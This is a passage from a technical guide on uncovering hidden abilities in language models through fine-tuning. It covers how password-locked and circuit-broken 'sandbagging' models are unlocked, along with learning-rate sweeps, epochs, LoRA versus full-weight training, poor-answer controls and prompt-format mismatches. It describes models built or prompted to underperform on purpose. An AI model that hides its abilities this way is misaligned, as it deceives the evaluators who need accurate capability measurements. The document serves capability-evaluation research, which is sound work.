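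The demonstrations did not need to cover every topic either. After training on one area of mathematics, the locked model recovered its performance in the others. Training on one group of MMLU subjects also helped with the rest, though how much it helped depended on the subjects.

For the code explanations, scores stayed well below the ceiling no matter how many demonstrations the researchers used. The locked model had learned its strong explanations from a model trained by reinforcement learning, whose explanations were better than those in the demonstrations. When the researchers used that model's explanations as demonstrations, the score came very close to the ceiling. Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, also left scores below the ceiling, although the locked model did better than Llama 7B itself. A better learning rate would probably not have closed these gaps, since the demonstrations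 caused them.

Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions we can draw from some real evaluations. For example, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier version of Claude. If the newer model could do better than those answers, the training may not have brought that ability out.

A small number of demonstrations may not be enough to unlock other models. In a toy task, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it through fine-tuning.

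Hofstätter and colleagues tested ordinary password-locked models alongside harder-to-unlock ones built using circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning unlocked the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible, and their results suggest that combining it with other methods can help further.

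The type of task therefore affects how much harm a poor learning rate could do. A failed training run does little harm if prompting already brings out the ability and the evaluator keeps the prompted score, but it could completely hide an ability that only fine-tuning can bring out. Models that are harder to unlock also make a better test of a training recipe, since a model that can be unlocked with one demonstration may unlock under almost any reasonable settings.

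### How many passes over each example

Greenblatt and colleagues found that many epochs worked best, but the number depended on how many demonstrations they had. With k demonstrations, where k was below 256, they tried

256/k, 512/k and 1,024/k epochs

The model trained for 64, 128 or 256 epochs on 4 demonstrations, and for 2, 4 or 8 epochs on 128 demonstrations. In both cases it processed 256, 512 or 1,024 examples in total, counting repeats. With 256 or more demonstrations, it trained for 1, 2 or 4 epochs.

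This rule prevents an evaluator from confusing the number of demonstrations with the amount of training. If she always trained for three epochs, the model would process 1,200 examples from a set of 400 demonstrations, but only 12 from a set of 4. At a learning rate as low as 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, 12 examples would hardly change the weights. The evaluator might then conclude that four demonstrations were too few to reveal the ability, when the model had not trained on them for long enough.

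The researchers chose among the three options by average score over three seeds. They used the same problems to make this choice and to compute the final scores, which can make the final scores slightly too high.

Epochs and learning rate partly make up for each other. In a direction with curvature λ, the share of the distance still left after n steps is

(1 − ηλ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−ηλn)

when ηλ is small. Halving the rate and doubling the number of steps leaves this nearly unchanged. In the flat direction of the earlier example, 150 steps at 0.01 leave 22.1% of the distance, and 300 steps at 0.005 leave 22.2%. A low score may therefore come from too few epochs or too low a rate, and raising either one can help. More epochs will not rescue a rate that is too high, because each extra step does further damage.

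### Training on poor answers as a control

Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their locked models on poor answers from the weak model that the locked models had learned to imitate. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, although this training should have left them roughly unchanged. The rise was largest when training lasted four times as many epochs as they used for good demonstrations.

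The score increase from poor demonstrations could explain only a small part of their main results, because good demonstrations raised scores much more. The increase also depended on how they had built the lock. They first trained the MMLU model to copy another model's probabilities for each answer, and poor demonstrations unlocked this version much more easily than the one they later trained on the correct answers.

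In preliminary follow-up experiments, some of the same researchers trained a locked maths model for 200 steps on just two poor solutions, and it became substantially better at maths. Adding random noise to the weights did not have this effect, so disturbing the model is not enough. Training on 64 poor solutions together had a smaller effect than training on a few.

The researchers could not fully explain the effect. One partial explanation is that even a poor solution contains some text that a good one would also contain, and memorising that text can push the model back towards its stronger behaviour. When they trained the model only on the parts of each solution that its weak behaviour predicted better than its stronger behaviour did, the effect shrank by about half.

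An evaluator can add the same check to her protocol by replacing the good answers with poor ones while keeping the questions, format, number of examples, learning rate and epochs the same. In the invented example, suppose the model scores 42% with a prompt, 61% after training on good answers and 50% after training on poor ones. Then the model gained 8 of the 19 points without good answers to learn from.

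Those 8 points mean different things for different models. With a password-locked model, they suggest that almost any training would unlock it, so less of the recovery is due to the recipe. With an ordinary model, they are evidence that the ability was already there, since the model is unlikely to have learned the subject from poor answers and may just have learned the answer format. The 8 points are only a rough estimate, because poor answers also teach the model to make mistakes. Repeating the control with four times as many epochs would cover the setting in which Greenblatt and colleagues saw the strongest effect.

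### Many passes over long reasoning

More recently, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) studied repetition with long worked reasoning, where a single answer can run to thousands of tokens, in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained three small open base models for 51,200 steps each, with one example per step, and varied the number of different examples, from 51,200 seen once to a few hundred seen many times. The scores below are averages over two years of AIME competition problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

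| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B scored more than twice as high after 128 epochs on 400 examples as after one epoch on 51,200. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, did best at 8 epochs and lost most of its gain with further training. An evaluator who used 128 epochs for every model would therefore badly underestimate Qwen3-4B.

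Much of the improvement came from models learning to finish their answers. Kopiczko and colleagues cut off answers after 30,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. On GPQA, Olmo3-7B finished 31% of its answers after one epoch and 99% after 16. Its overall score rose from 13% to 40%, although its accuracy on finished answers went from 43% to 41%. Its reasoning may also have improved, because the few answers it finished after one epoch may have been to easier questions. An evaluator should record how many answers are cut off before treating a low score as a lack of ability.

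Olmo3-7B's benchmark scores kept improving with more epochs even as its loss on held-out examples rose. Rising held-out loss normally means that a model is overfitting, so the common rule of stopping when it rises would have ended training too early. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest watching training accuracy instead, meaning how often the model's top prediction for the next piece of text matches the demonstration. Gains levelled off as training accuracy approached 100%. Qwen3-4B scored best at 96%, and its score was already falling at 99.9%.

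The researchers chose each model's learning rate using a single epoch over 51,200 examples, then kept it for all the other runs. This should have favoured training for a single epoch, which makes its poor result more convincing. But Qwen3-4B may have declined partly because the learning rate was too high for so much repetition. The researchers also list only one random seed, so small differences between rows of the table may be due to chance.

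Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. After 16 passes over 400 examples, Olmo3-7B scored 29.3% on GPQA when trained on wrong solutions and 23.4% when trained on correct ones. On AIME 2024, it scored 40.0% and 37.3%. A long solution can contain a lot of sound reasoning before its mistake, and the wrong solutions may also have come from harder problems. For tasks like these, a poor-answer control needs answers with poor reasoning throughout, because a wrong final answer alone may change little.

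*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) supports repeating examples when the amount of training is fixed, but a wider range of examples also helped. Over 640 training steps with the same batch size, Qwen3-14B-Base did better after eight passes through 2,500 examples than after one pass through 20,000. It did better still after eight passes through all 20,000, which required larger batches to fit into the same number of steps.

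The best number of epochs can also change if more training follows. *Solvent* (2026) describes a model trained to plan how to make chemical compounds, first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, three epochs of demonstrations gave a higher score than one. Afterwards, the model trained for one epoch scored 53.40%, and the model trained for three scored 47.43%. The extra epochs had made the model's answers less varied, so reinforcement learning had fewer alternatives to build on. An evaluator who plans to use both methods should therefore choose the number of epochs by the score after reinforcement learning.

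### A minimal sweep

A learning-rate sweep is a set of training runs that differ only in their learning rate. The useful range can span several powers of ten, so the rates should increase by a constant factor. Lee and colleagues used four rates for every tenfold range, so each was about 1.8 times the one before. An evaluator with less computing power could cover a hundredfold range by starting with five rates, each about three times the last. The middle rate can be a published one for the same optimiser and kind of training.

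Lee and colleagues' results for Gemma-3-1B suggest that this spacing is fine enough. Neighboring rates in the first table above differ by a factor of about three, and the table includes the best of all twelve rates for each method. If the evaluator had used only the rates in between, her best score would have been 0.6 points lower for standard LoRA and 0.1 points lower for PiSSA.

The range of learning rates matters more than the spacing between them. If she had trained standard LoRA at five rates from 0.00002 to 0.0002, her scores would have risen steadily from 9.1% to 17.5%. When the best result is at the edge of the range, she needs to extend the range in that direction. The next two rates that Lee and colleagues tried would have raised her best score to 20.5%, and still higher rates would have shown the score falling again.

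If scores are clearly lower at both ends of the range of learning rates, the peak lies inside it. The rates next to the best one may do almost as well, and their order may be due to chance. With 100 validation questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the evaluator can't reliably choose between rates that score 60% and 62%. Either would do, but she needs to see that a much lower rate leaves the ability hidden and a much higher one damages the model.

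If the training loss has hardly fallen by the end of training, the weights probably moved too little. If it jumps around or rises, the learning rate is probably too high. A test on an unrelated task can reveal damage to the model that doesn't show up on the target task.

Once she has a rate, she can try halving and doubling the number of epochs. If a different number works better, she should test the neighbouring rates again, since the best rate may have moved. Training each version separately is safer than saving copies during one long run, because most training programs lower the learning rate towards the end, and a copy saved halfway through has missed that stage. Kopiczko and colleagues trained every combination from the beginning for a fair comparison.

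The sweep takes ten runs: five learning rates, two other epoch counts, two repeated rates and one control with poor answers. Greenblatt and colleagues ran each of their fine-tuning runs on written answers in about one hour on a single high-end graphics processor, so a sweep of this size takes little compute for a model with 7 billion weights. It would take far more for the largest models.

Sometimes fine-tuning leaves the score close to the prompted score at every learning rate below the one that breaks the model. If more epochs don't help either, the evaluator has little reason to keep adjusting these two settings. The demonstrations may be too weak or in the wrong format, or the model may lack the ability.

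## Training a small adapter or all the weights

A score may also hardly move at any learning rate because training could change too little of the model. Full-weight training can change every weight but needs a lot of memory, so many evaluators train a small LoRA adapter instead. If the score stays low, they have to consider whether full-weight training would have raised it.

### How an adapter changes a layer

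A layer of a language model takes in a list of numbers, x, and multiplies it by a large table of weights, the matrix W. Full-weight training changes W itself. LoRA freezes W and adds a second path beside it:

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

Here h is the layer's output, and A and B are the two trainable matrices. A reduces x to r numbers, and B expands them to the size of the output. The rank, r, limits how complicated a change the adapter can make. The evaluator picks a constant scaling factor, α, before training, and the multiplier α/r sets how strongly the second path affects h. Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter has no effect until training changes B.

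Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, the adapter has

2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072

trainable numbers, or 0.8% as many. At rank 256 it has 12.5% as many.

Training an adapter instead of all the weights mainly saves memory. For every weight it trains, the program has to store a gradient and some running averages as well as the weight itself. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that full-weight training usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while training an adapter takes only slightly more. An adapter also cuts the computation per training pass by nearly a third.

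The evaluator also has to decide which layers receive adapters. Language models alternate between attention layers, which combine information from different places in the text, and MLP layers, which process each place separately and hold most of the weights. "LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many researchers did so, though the recent trend is to adapt every layer.

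### Why a learning rate means little on its own

The product BA is a sum of r terms, each made from one column of B and one row of A. Adam, a widely used optimiser, moves every trained number by roughly η at each step, however large or small the gradient is. On the first step, each term therefore changes the layer by an amount proportional to

αη/r

which is the effective step size. All r terms push the output in the same direction at first, so the first step of the whole adapter is proportional to r times this, or αη. Doubling α has the same effect on that step as doubling the learning rate. The two differ later on, because a higher learning rate also makes A move faster and a higher α does not.

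Three recent recipes use a learning rate of 0.0002. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained adapters of rank 16 and 64 with α equal to the rank. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to repeating the Thinking Machines experiments with Hugging Face software, has an example with a rank of 256 and an α of 16. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, used a rank of 16 and an α of 64, but divided α by the square root of the rank, which makes the multiplier 16. The table gives the size of the first step for each recipe.

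| Recipe | Rank | Multiplier | Step per term | Step of whole adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α equal to rank | 16 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0032 |
| α equal to rank | 64 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0128 |
| α = 16, divided by rank | 256 | 0.0625 | 0.0000125 | 0.0032 |
| α = 64, divided by root of rank | 16 | 16 | 0.0032 | 0.0512 |

The step per term is 256 times larger in the last row than in the row above it, and the whole adapter's step is 16 times larger. This comparison is rough because the recipes are for different models and the first step also depends on the random numbers in A. All four runs would seem to train equally hard if you knew only the learning rate.

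Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, worked out how the best learning rate should change with LoRA rank. Their heavily simplified theory assumes one trainable layer and an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient, but the patterns it predicted also appeared in their experiments on language, images and reinforcement learning.

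With random numbers in A and a multiplier fixed at 1, the best learning rate falls with the square root of the rank, so an adapter with four times the rank needs half the rate. If the multiplier is 1/r, the best rate is about the same at every rank. In tests on Llama-3.2-1B, however, training with this multiplier became unstable at rates only slightly above the best one. The third set-up tested starts with random numbers in B and zeros in A, with a multiplier of 1. Its best rate was also about the same at every rank, and matched the best rate for full-weight training.

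### When adapters keep up

Early comparisons often favoured full-weight training. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. As Alderete and colleagues recount, adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full-weight training in both continued pretraining and instruction tuning. Rank 256 closed the gap only in instruction tuning. An ordinary adapter also could not have copied the changes that full-weight training made to the weights, because reproducing 90% of their variance would have taken 10 to 100 times the usual rank.

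Thinking Machines later compared adapters with full-weight training on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and trying a range of learning rates for every set-up. On one dataset of instructions and another of long reasoning, high-rank adapters learned about as quickly as full-weight training and reached about the same loss. Low-rank adapters learned as quickly at first but then slowed down. This happened sooner at lower ranks, which suggests that the adapters were running out of capacity.

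An evaluator can roughly calculate when to worry about this. Thinking Machines cites research in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight. In the invented example, each of the 400 training answers is one of four letters, so together they contain at most 800 bits. A rank-1 adapter on a single 4,096 by 4,096 layer has 8,192 trainable weights, so at that rate it could store about 16,000 bits, roughly 20 times as many as it would need to memorise the answers.

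Suppose she instead trains on 50,000 worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each. At about one bit per token, that is 500 million bits, which would need 250 million weights. A rank-16 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 44 million weights, and a rank-256 adapter has 700 million. This estimate overstates the need, since a model can learn from examples without memorising them, but it suggests that rank 16 is risky for so much data.

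Adapters on the attention layers alone fell behind even with little data, and raising their rank did not make up for it. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter on the attention layers did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the MLP layers, although both had about 250 million trainable parameters. Adding attention adapters to the MLP ones did not improve results further.

On 10,000 reasoning examples, larger batches also hurt adapters more than full-weight training, whatever the adapter's rank. Both methods did best with small batches, so an evaluator can avoid the problem by using them. Hugging Face's guide recommends keeping batches below 32 examples.

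The experiments also confirmed that adapters need about ten times the learning rate of full-weight training. The ratio was 9.8 in a fit to 14 Llama and Qwen models, and Thinking Machines has no adequate explanation for it. Preliminary evidence put the ratio nearer 15 for runs of under about 100 steps. Changes to A have almost no effect while B is still close to zero, so an adapter learns slowly at first, and a short run ends before learning speeds up. The invented example has 150 steps, so the right ratio for it may be between 10 and 15. The tenfold rule also assumes that B starts at zero, as is usual. In Chen and colleagues' third set-up, the right ratio was about one.

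These supervised experiments measured loss, and Kopiczko and colleagues' work on repeated examples showed that loss and benchmark scores can move in opposite directions. Thinking Machines did measure accuracy in its reinforcement learning experiments on maths problems, where even rank-1 adapters matched full-weight training. Each attempt in reinforcement learning is marked only right or wrong, so it supplies about one bit of information. At that rate, 320,000 attempts supply far less information than a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B can hold in its 3 million numbers. Hugging Face also found that the adapter performed about as well as full-weight training on a smaller model, SmolLM3-3B, with a learning rate of 0.00001 for the adapter and 0.000001 for all the weights.

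### Fifteen runs of each method

Alderete and colleagues compared task scores directly, using small models (about 400 million weights) trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe. This is ordinary classification research, but the design is unusually careful. They ran each method with 15 seeds and fixed their analysis in advance, including a rule that a difference of less than 2 points would count as no difference. Their adapters had rank 16 and covered every attention and MLP layer. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe prompts and on unsafe ones.

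The main test used an encoder, a type of model that reads a whole text at once and is often used for classification. Full-weight training scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%. The 90% confidence interval for the gap ran from 1.17 to 2.95 points, so the gap was probably real, but the researchers could not say whether it was larger than their 2-point margin. Ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored lower than the worst full-weight run, so a few unlucky runs do not explain the gap.

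The researchers first took both learning rates from earlier work, 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full-weight training. They later tried six rates for each method and compared the results on validation items. LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at the preset rate than at its best rate, while full-weight training scored only 0.2 points lower. Both methods did best at a quarter of the preset rate, so the tenfold ratio was right but both rates were too high. Full-weight training was much less sensitive to this error. At five times the preset rate it still scored 83.2%, while LoRA fell to 68.0%.

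When they repeated the main test at the better rates, LoRA scored 84.45% and full-weight training 84.07%. The interval for the gap now ran from a LoRA lead of 0.75 points to no difference, well within the margin. LoRA's improvement accounted for about three-quarters of the change in the gap. The rest came from full-weight training, which did slightly worse on the test set at the rate that had looked best on the validation set. The standard deviation across LoRA runs also fell from 2.0 points to 0.7.

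So a researcher who used a sensible published learning rate would have concluded that adapters bring out less ability, when most of the shortfall came from the rate. But the result may not extend to other data. At the preset rates, LoRA's deficit grew from 2 points to almost 6 on a separate set of prompts, many of them adversarial.

Alderete and colleagues also trained a decoder, the type of model that writes text, but kept its learning rates at the preset values. Full-weight training beat LoRA by 2.75 points when the decoder gave its label through a small added classifier and by 2.65 points when it wrote the label as a word. They then added a one-sentence reason after the label in the training examples, which closed the gap. LoRA rose 4.0 points to 82.7%, and full-weight training rose about 1.3 points to 82.6%.

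The reason comes after the label, so it can only have helped during training, not when the model chooses a label during the test. Extra length alone does not explain the gain, because adding the same fixed sentence to every example brought none. Training on reasons written for other prompts with the same label kept 60% of the gain. Part of the 4 points may come from a poor learning rate, since the decoder that wrote only a label scored 1.67 points higher when LoRA's rate was halved. But an evaluator who trains an adapter on letters alone, as in the invented example, may be giving it too little to learn from.

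### Models with hidden abilities

None of these comparisons tested a model that was hiding an ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* gives more direct evidence, because it used both kinds of training as baselines for a new method. Some of its models were told in the prompt to answer wrongly. Others were password-locked, some with circuit-breaking added. Each training run used four demonstrations, and the training scores in the table are averages over five runs. The first three rows are for MMLU.

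| Model and how its ability was hidden | LoRA | All weights | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, prompt | 64.9% | 68.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompt | 57.1% | 63.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompt | 60.1% | 62.4% | 51.3% |
| Mistral base, password | 39.2% | 28.2% | 57.8% |
| Mistral instruct, password | 21.5% | 17.8% | 51.4% |
| Mistral base, circuit-breaking | 55.2% | 58.4% | 26.8% |
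| Mistral instruct, circuit-breaking | 34.0% | 29.4% | 28.1% |

Full-weight training did better on all three models with the misleading prompt, while LoRA did better on three of the other four, but neither advantage is certain. For Qwen3-32B, the standard deviation between runs was 11 points with LoRA and 19 with full-weight training, so a 6.5-point gap between five-run averages could easily be due to chance. With sixteen demonstrations instead of four, that model's score after full-weight training rose to 73.8% with a standard deviation of only 2 points, so four demonstrations were evidently too few for full-weight training to work reliably.

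On the password-locked models, both kinds of training did worse than putting five examples in the prompt. The researchers tuned each method on a separate set of MMLU questions but didn't report the rank, α or learning rate. Since a plausible learning rate lowered LoRA's score by several points in Alderete and colleagues' experiment, we can't tell whether adapters were unsuited to these models or the settings were poor.

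Success on a password-locked model can also make adapters look better than they are. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* created the locks in eleven models by training LoRA adapters. Such a lock is a low-rank change to the weights, so another low-rank change should be able to cancel it. The locks were also simple inside the model, since resetting its internal activity along one direction at each of a few layers recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance. An ability missing for more complicated reasons might need a larger change than an adapter can make. To test a fine-tuning recipe properly, an evaluator would want at least one model locked by full-weight training.

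### What an adapter-only score can rule out

Full-weight training can produce every model that an adapter can, because adding (α/r)BA to W gives an ordinary matrix. The best model that full-weight training could find is therefore at least as good as the best one an adapter could find, so evaluators can't treat an adapter's score as a ceiling on full-weight training. In practice neither method finds the best model, which is how LoRA could outperform full-weight training on the password-locked models.

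If an adapter brings a model to a dangerous level on new questions, anyone with the weights can do the same, so a high adapter score is informative whichever method an attacker would use. A low score doesn't rule out a higher one from training all the weights, and it may not even be the highest score an adapter can reach.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues, for example, trained four models with adapters of rank 16 or 64, either on two of the attention matrices or on all the main layers, and saved a copy after each of five epochs. The best of the 20 versions of Qwen3-8B scored 76.8% on GSM8K. They then applied SafeLoRA, which adjusts a finished adapter to preserve the model's refusals of harmful requests, without any further training. The best adjusted version scored 81.6%. For Qwen3-4B, the same step raised the best score from 72.8% to 79.1%. SafeLoRA lowered accuracy more often than it raised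 it, and some of the gain may be luck in picking the best version, but the search over rank, layers and epochs clearly did not find the highest score these two models could reach.

An evaluator can't use the study to choose a rank or which layers to adapt, because it reports only averages over the four combinations. It also did not include full-weight training. The learning rate and the multiplier were the same at both ranks. By Chen and colleagues' rule, the larger adapters should have had half the learning rate of the smaller ones, so even separate results for each rank would have mixed the effect of rank with the effect of a poorly matched learning rate.

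*Reference-Grafting* cites an argument by Che and colleagues (2025) that tests which alter a model's weights or internal activity come closer to an upper bound than prompting does. This is a good reason to include such tests, but a test that works badly does not establish an upper bound, as the low training scores on the password-locked models show.

On the worst-case view, a low adapter score is a reason to keep testing. The easy steps are to put adapters on every layer, keep the batches small, repeat the learning-rate sweep, and raise the rank until the score stops improving. Trying other LoRA variants is less likely to help, since Lee and colleagues found little difference between them at well-chosen learning rates.

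The evaluator then needs at least a few full-weight runs for comparison. She can start them at a tenth of the adapter's best learning rate. Or she can tune an adapter in Chen and colleagues' third set-up and use its learning rate unchanged, which avoids a sweep with all the weights. Suppose the best adapter in the invented example scores 61% on the validation questions and full-weight training scores 62%. With only 100 questions, a one-point gap is no evidence of a difference, so she has some support for relying on adapters for this model and task. If full-weight training scores 75%, she should use it for the final test and stop treating adapter scores as a guide to the model's limits.

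For the largest models, she may not be able to afford even one full-weight run. The attention-head paper used only LoRA on Llama-3.3-70B. She can compare the two methods on a smaller model from the same family, though matching scores there might not hold at the larger size. Otherwise, she should limit her conclusion to attackers who also train adapters. Such attackers include many people who might download a large model, because they face the same memory requirements as she does, but not a well-funded group that can train all the weights.

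## How the training examples are formatted

A low adapter score may be caused by the format of the training examples rather than by the adapter. A model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the same question can be turned into many different sequences. The evaluator decides what surrounds the question, what form the answer takes, where the answer ends and which tokens count towards the loss. In published experiments, each of these choices has changed scores by ten points or more.

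### Templates and system prompts

A chat model takes conversations in a fixed layout called the chat template. Special tokens mark where the user's message starts and ends and where the reply begins. The conversation may open with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions.

In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured how much the template matters for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small and now old model. They fine-tuned it on GSM8K with each of five templates, using three seeds, and tested every trained model under all five. Two templates were plain text: a minimal one and a wordier one from Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. Two were chat versions of these, with Llama's own chat markers. The fifth was the minimal chat template with a long safety instruction as its system prompt. Each column of the table is a test template.

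| Trained with | Minimal text | Alpaca text | Minimal chat | Alpaca chat | Chat with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.3% | 9.1% | 20.3% | 20.6% | 6.5% |
| Minimal text | 33.0% | 27.0% | 31.9% | 27.0% | 23.8% |
| Alpaca text | 6.1% | 34.0% | 21.3% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Minimal chat | 25.1% | 20.8% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.0% |
| Alpaca chat | 7.5% | 32.5% | 15.6% | 33.1% | 21.8% |
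| Chat with system prompt | 20.9% | 29.3% | 31.6% | 31.0% | 33.5% |

Before training, the system prompt alone lowered the model's score by 14 points. After training, the choice of template hardly mattered as long as the researchers trained and tested with the same one: all five scored 33% or 34%. But the apparent gain from training was 12 points with the Alpaca chat template and 27 with the system prompt, because the starting scores were different.

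The developer's template does not always give the best starting score. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), applying the chat template lowered the accuracy of all six models on a sample of 200 maths questions. *CaLLM* (2026) reports that an untuned Gemma 3 model averaged 0.31 on one group of tasks with the Alpaca template and 0.21 with its own, though the two templates tied on another group. An evaluator who wants to know what training added should therefore try a few templates for the prompted score too, using the validation questions.

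Base models may not follow a chat template at all. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B did not follow one until an adapter was also added to its output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into token probabilities. Recipes that adapt "every layer" usually leave this layer out. The base version of Qwen3-8B already followed its template.

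### When the test prompt differs from the training prompt

The low scores in the table come from training with one prompt and testing with another, which is probably the most common formatting mistake. The model trained on Alpaca text scored 6.1% with the minimal text template, less than half the untrained model's score with that template. Three of the twenty mismatched pairs scored below the untrained model. The others still showed a gain, though often a smaller one than the matched pair, and an evaluator who sees a modest gain has no reason to suspect a mistake.

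Much smaller differences can matter. In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) give an example of two prompts that differ by one word and produce accuracies of 86% and 67%. When they trained adapters for Llama-3-8B on a fixed, human-written prompt, accuracy on Winogrande, a commonsense reasoning test, had a standard deviation of 8 points across new wordings. Training on many wordings reduced it to 0.8 points. Training on a single template can still produce gains that hold across wordings. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), 12 models learned from one template to draw random numbers from a stated distribution, and each did better on its worst wording than its untrained version did on its best.

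If the evaluator wants the best score on her own test, she only has to use the same prompt in training and testing, as an attacker would. She needs several wordings if her claim is about users who write their own prompts. Training on varied prompts helps these users only partly. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compared several ways of doing this, and the gap between the best and worst wording was still 40% to 57% of performance. The paper tested on kinds of task absent from training, which is harder than the evaluator's case.

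Mismatches are easy to miss because programs assemble the prompts out of sight. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a missing newline or a trailing space can significantly degrade a trained model. *Ekka* (2026), a study of 70 silent errors in software that runs language models, puts 25.5% of them in a category that includes wrongly configured chat templates. The most common symptom across all 70 errors was text that looked fine but scored lower on benchmarks.

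To find a mismatch, the evaluator can run one question through both the training program and the test program and print the tokens and their ID numbers up to where the answer begins. The two sequences should be identical. Suppose the training prompt ends with "Answer:" and the demonstrated answer is a space followed by C, which many models treat as a single token. If the test prompt ends with "Answer:" and a space, it looks the same on the screen, but the model has to produce C without the space, which is a different token from the one it learned.

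The printout can also show a start-of-text marker that appears twice, a default system prompt that only one program adds, or a reasoning mode that is on in one program and off in the other. In Qwen3 models, reasoning mode is a template setting, and *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) gives scores with it on and off.

The check is easy to automate. The Laguna developers' training program compares the two strings after every generation step and stops if they differ. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, recommends using the same code to build both prompts and storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of the template's text with every run. It also describes format errors that are frequent in the test but absent in training as a sign of a mismatch.

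### Splitting a gain into format and accuracy

If u is the share of answers that the scorer cannot read and a is the accuracy on the rest, then

score = (1 − u) × a

In the invented example, suppose 25% of the prompted answers were unreadable, perhaps because the model wrote a paragraph without naming a letter, and 56% of the rest were right. The score is 0.75 × 0.56, or 42%. If training cut the unreadable answers to 1% and left accuracy on the readable ones unchanged, the score would be 0.99 × 0.56, or 55%. So about 13 of the 19 points gained could come from format alone. The other 6 would come from accuracy on readable answers rising from 56% to about 62%.

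This split assumes that the unreadable answers would have been right as often as the readable ones, which may be false, since a model may ramble mostly on questions it cannot answer. The evaluator can check by reading the 125 unreadable answers among her 500 prompted ones. A strict score counts only answers in the required form, while a lenient score also credits any reply that clearly chooses the right option. If 70 of the 125 do so, the lenient score before training is 56%. If only 20 do, it is 46%. After training, just five answers are unreadable, so the lenient score is between 61% and 62%. The lenient gain is then about 6 points in the first case and about 16 in the second.

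She should therefore report the strict score, the lenient score and the share of unreadable answers, each before and after training. *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) does part of this by separately computing the share of outputs in the required format. On the worst-case view, the lenient score before training matters most for judging what the training added, because a malicious user can find the answer in a rambling paragraph as well as read it from a single letter.

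### The end-of-answer token

A model stops writing when it produces a special end token. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) describe a model that did not learn to produce this token during continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens, a much larger operation than fine-tuning for an evaluation. The model's scores rose on 15 of 16 benchmarks but fell from 47.3% to 25.1% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks.

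The model seemed to have become worse at reasoning because the training program had left the end token out of the loss. On the 5,545 BBH questions with a fixed set of possible answers, its extracted answer began with the right one 69% of the time, up from 50% before the extra training. But it then kept writing, often starting an imaginary web page, and the strict scorer accepted only 37% of these answers. When the researchers put the token back in the loss and trained on the same data, the BBH score rose to 66.4%.

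Strict scoring had made an improvement look like a collapse. But checking only how an answer begins is too generous. It would accept "(A) and (B)", one of the replies Li and colleagues list, when the right answer was (A).

The same fault can occur in supervised fine-tuning. Some programs use the end token as padding, the filler that makes all the examples in a batch equally long, and then exclude padding from the loss, which can also exclude the end token that finishes a demonstration. The evaluator should check that each demonstration finishes with the end token and that the loss includes it. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) states that its loss covers the answer, the formatting tags and the tokens that end the reply.

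### Loss on the answer or on the question too

Most recipes mask the question, meaning they leave it out of the loss. The AI company Cohere did this for the model described in *Command A* (2025). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason: the model should learn to reply, and training on the prompt wastes effort and can make the model memorise prompts. If the question is 150 tokens long and the answer is one letter plus an end token, the answer makes up only 2 of the 152 tokens in an unmasked loss.

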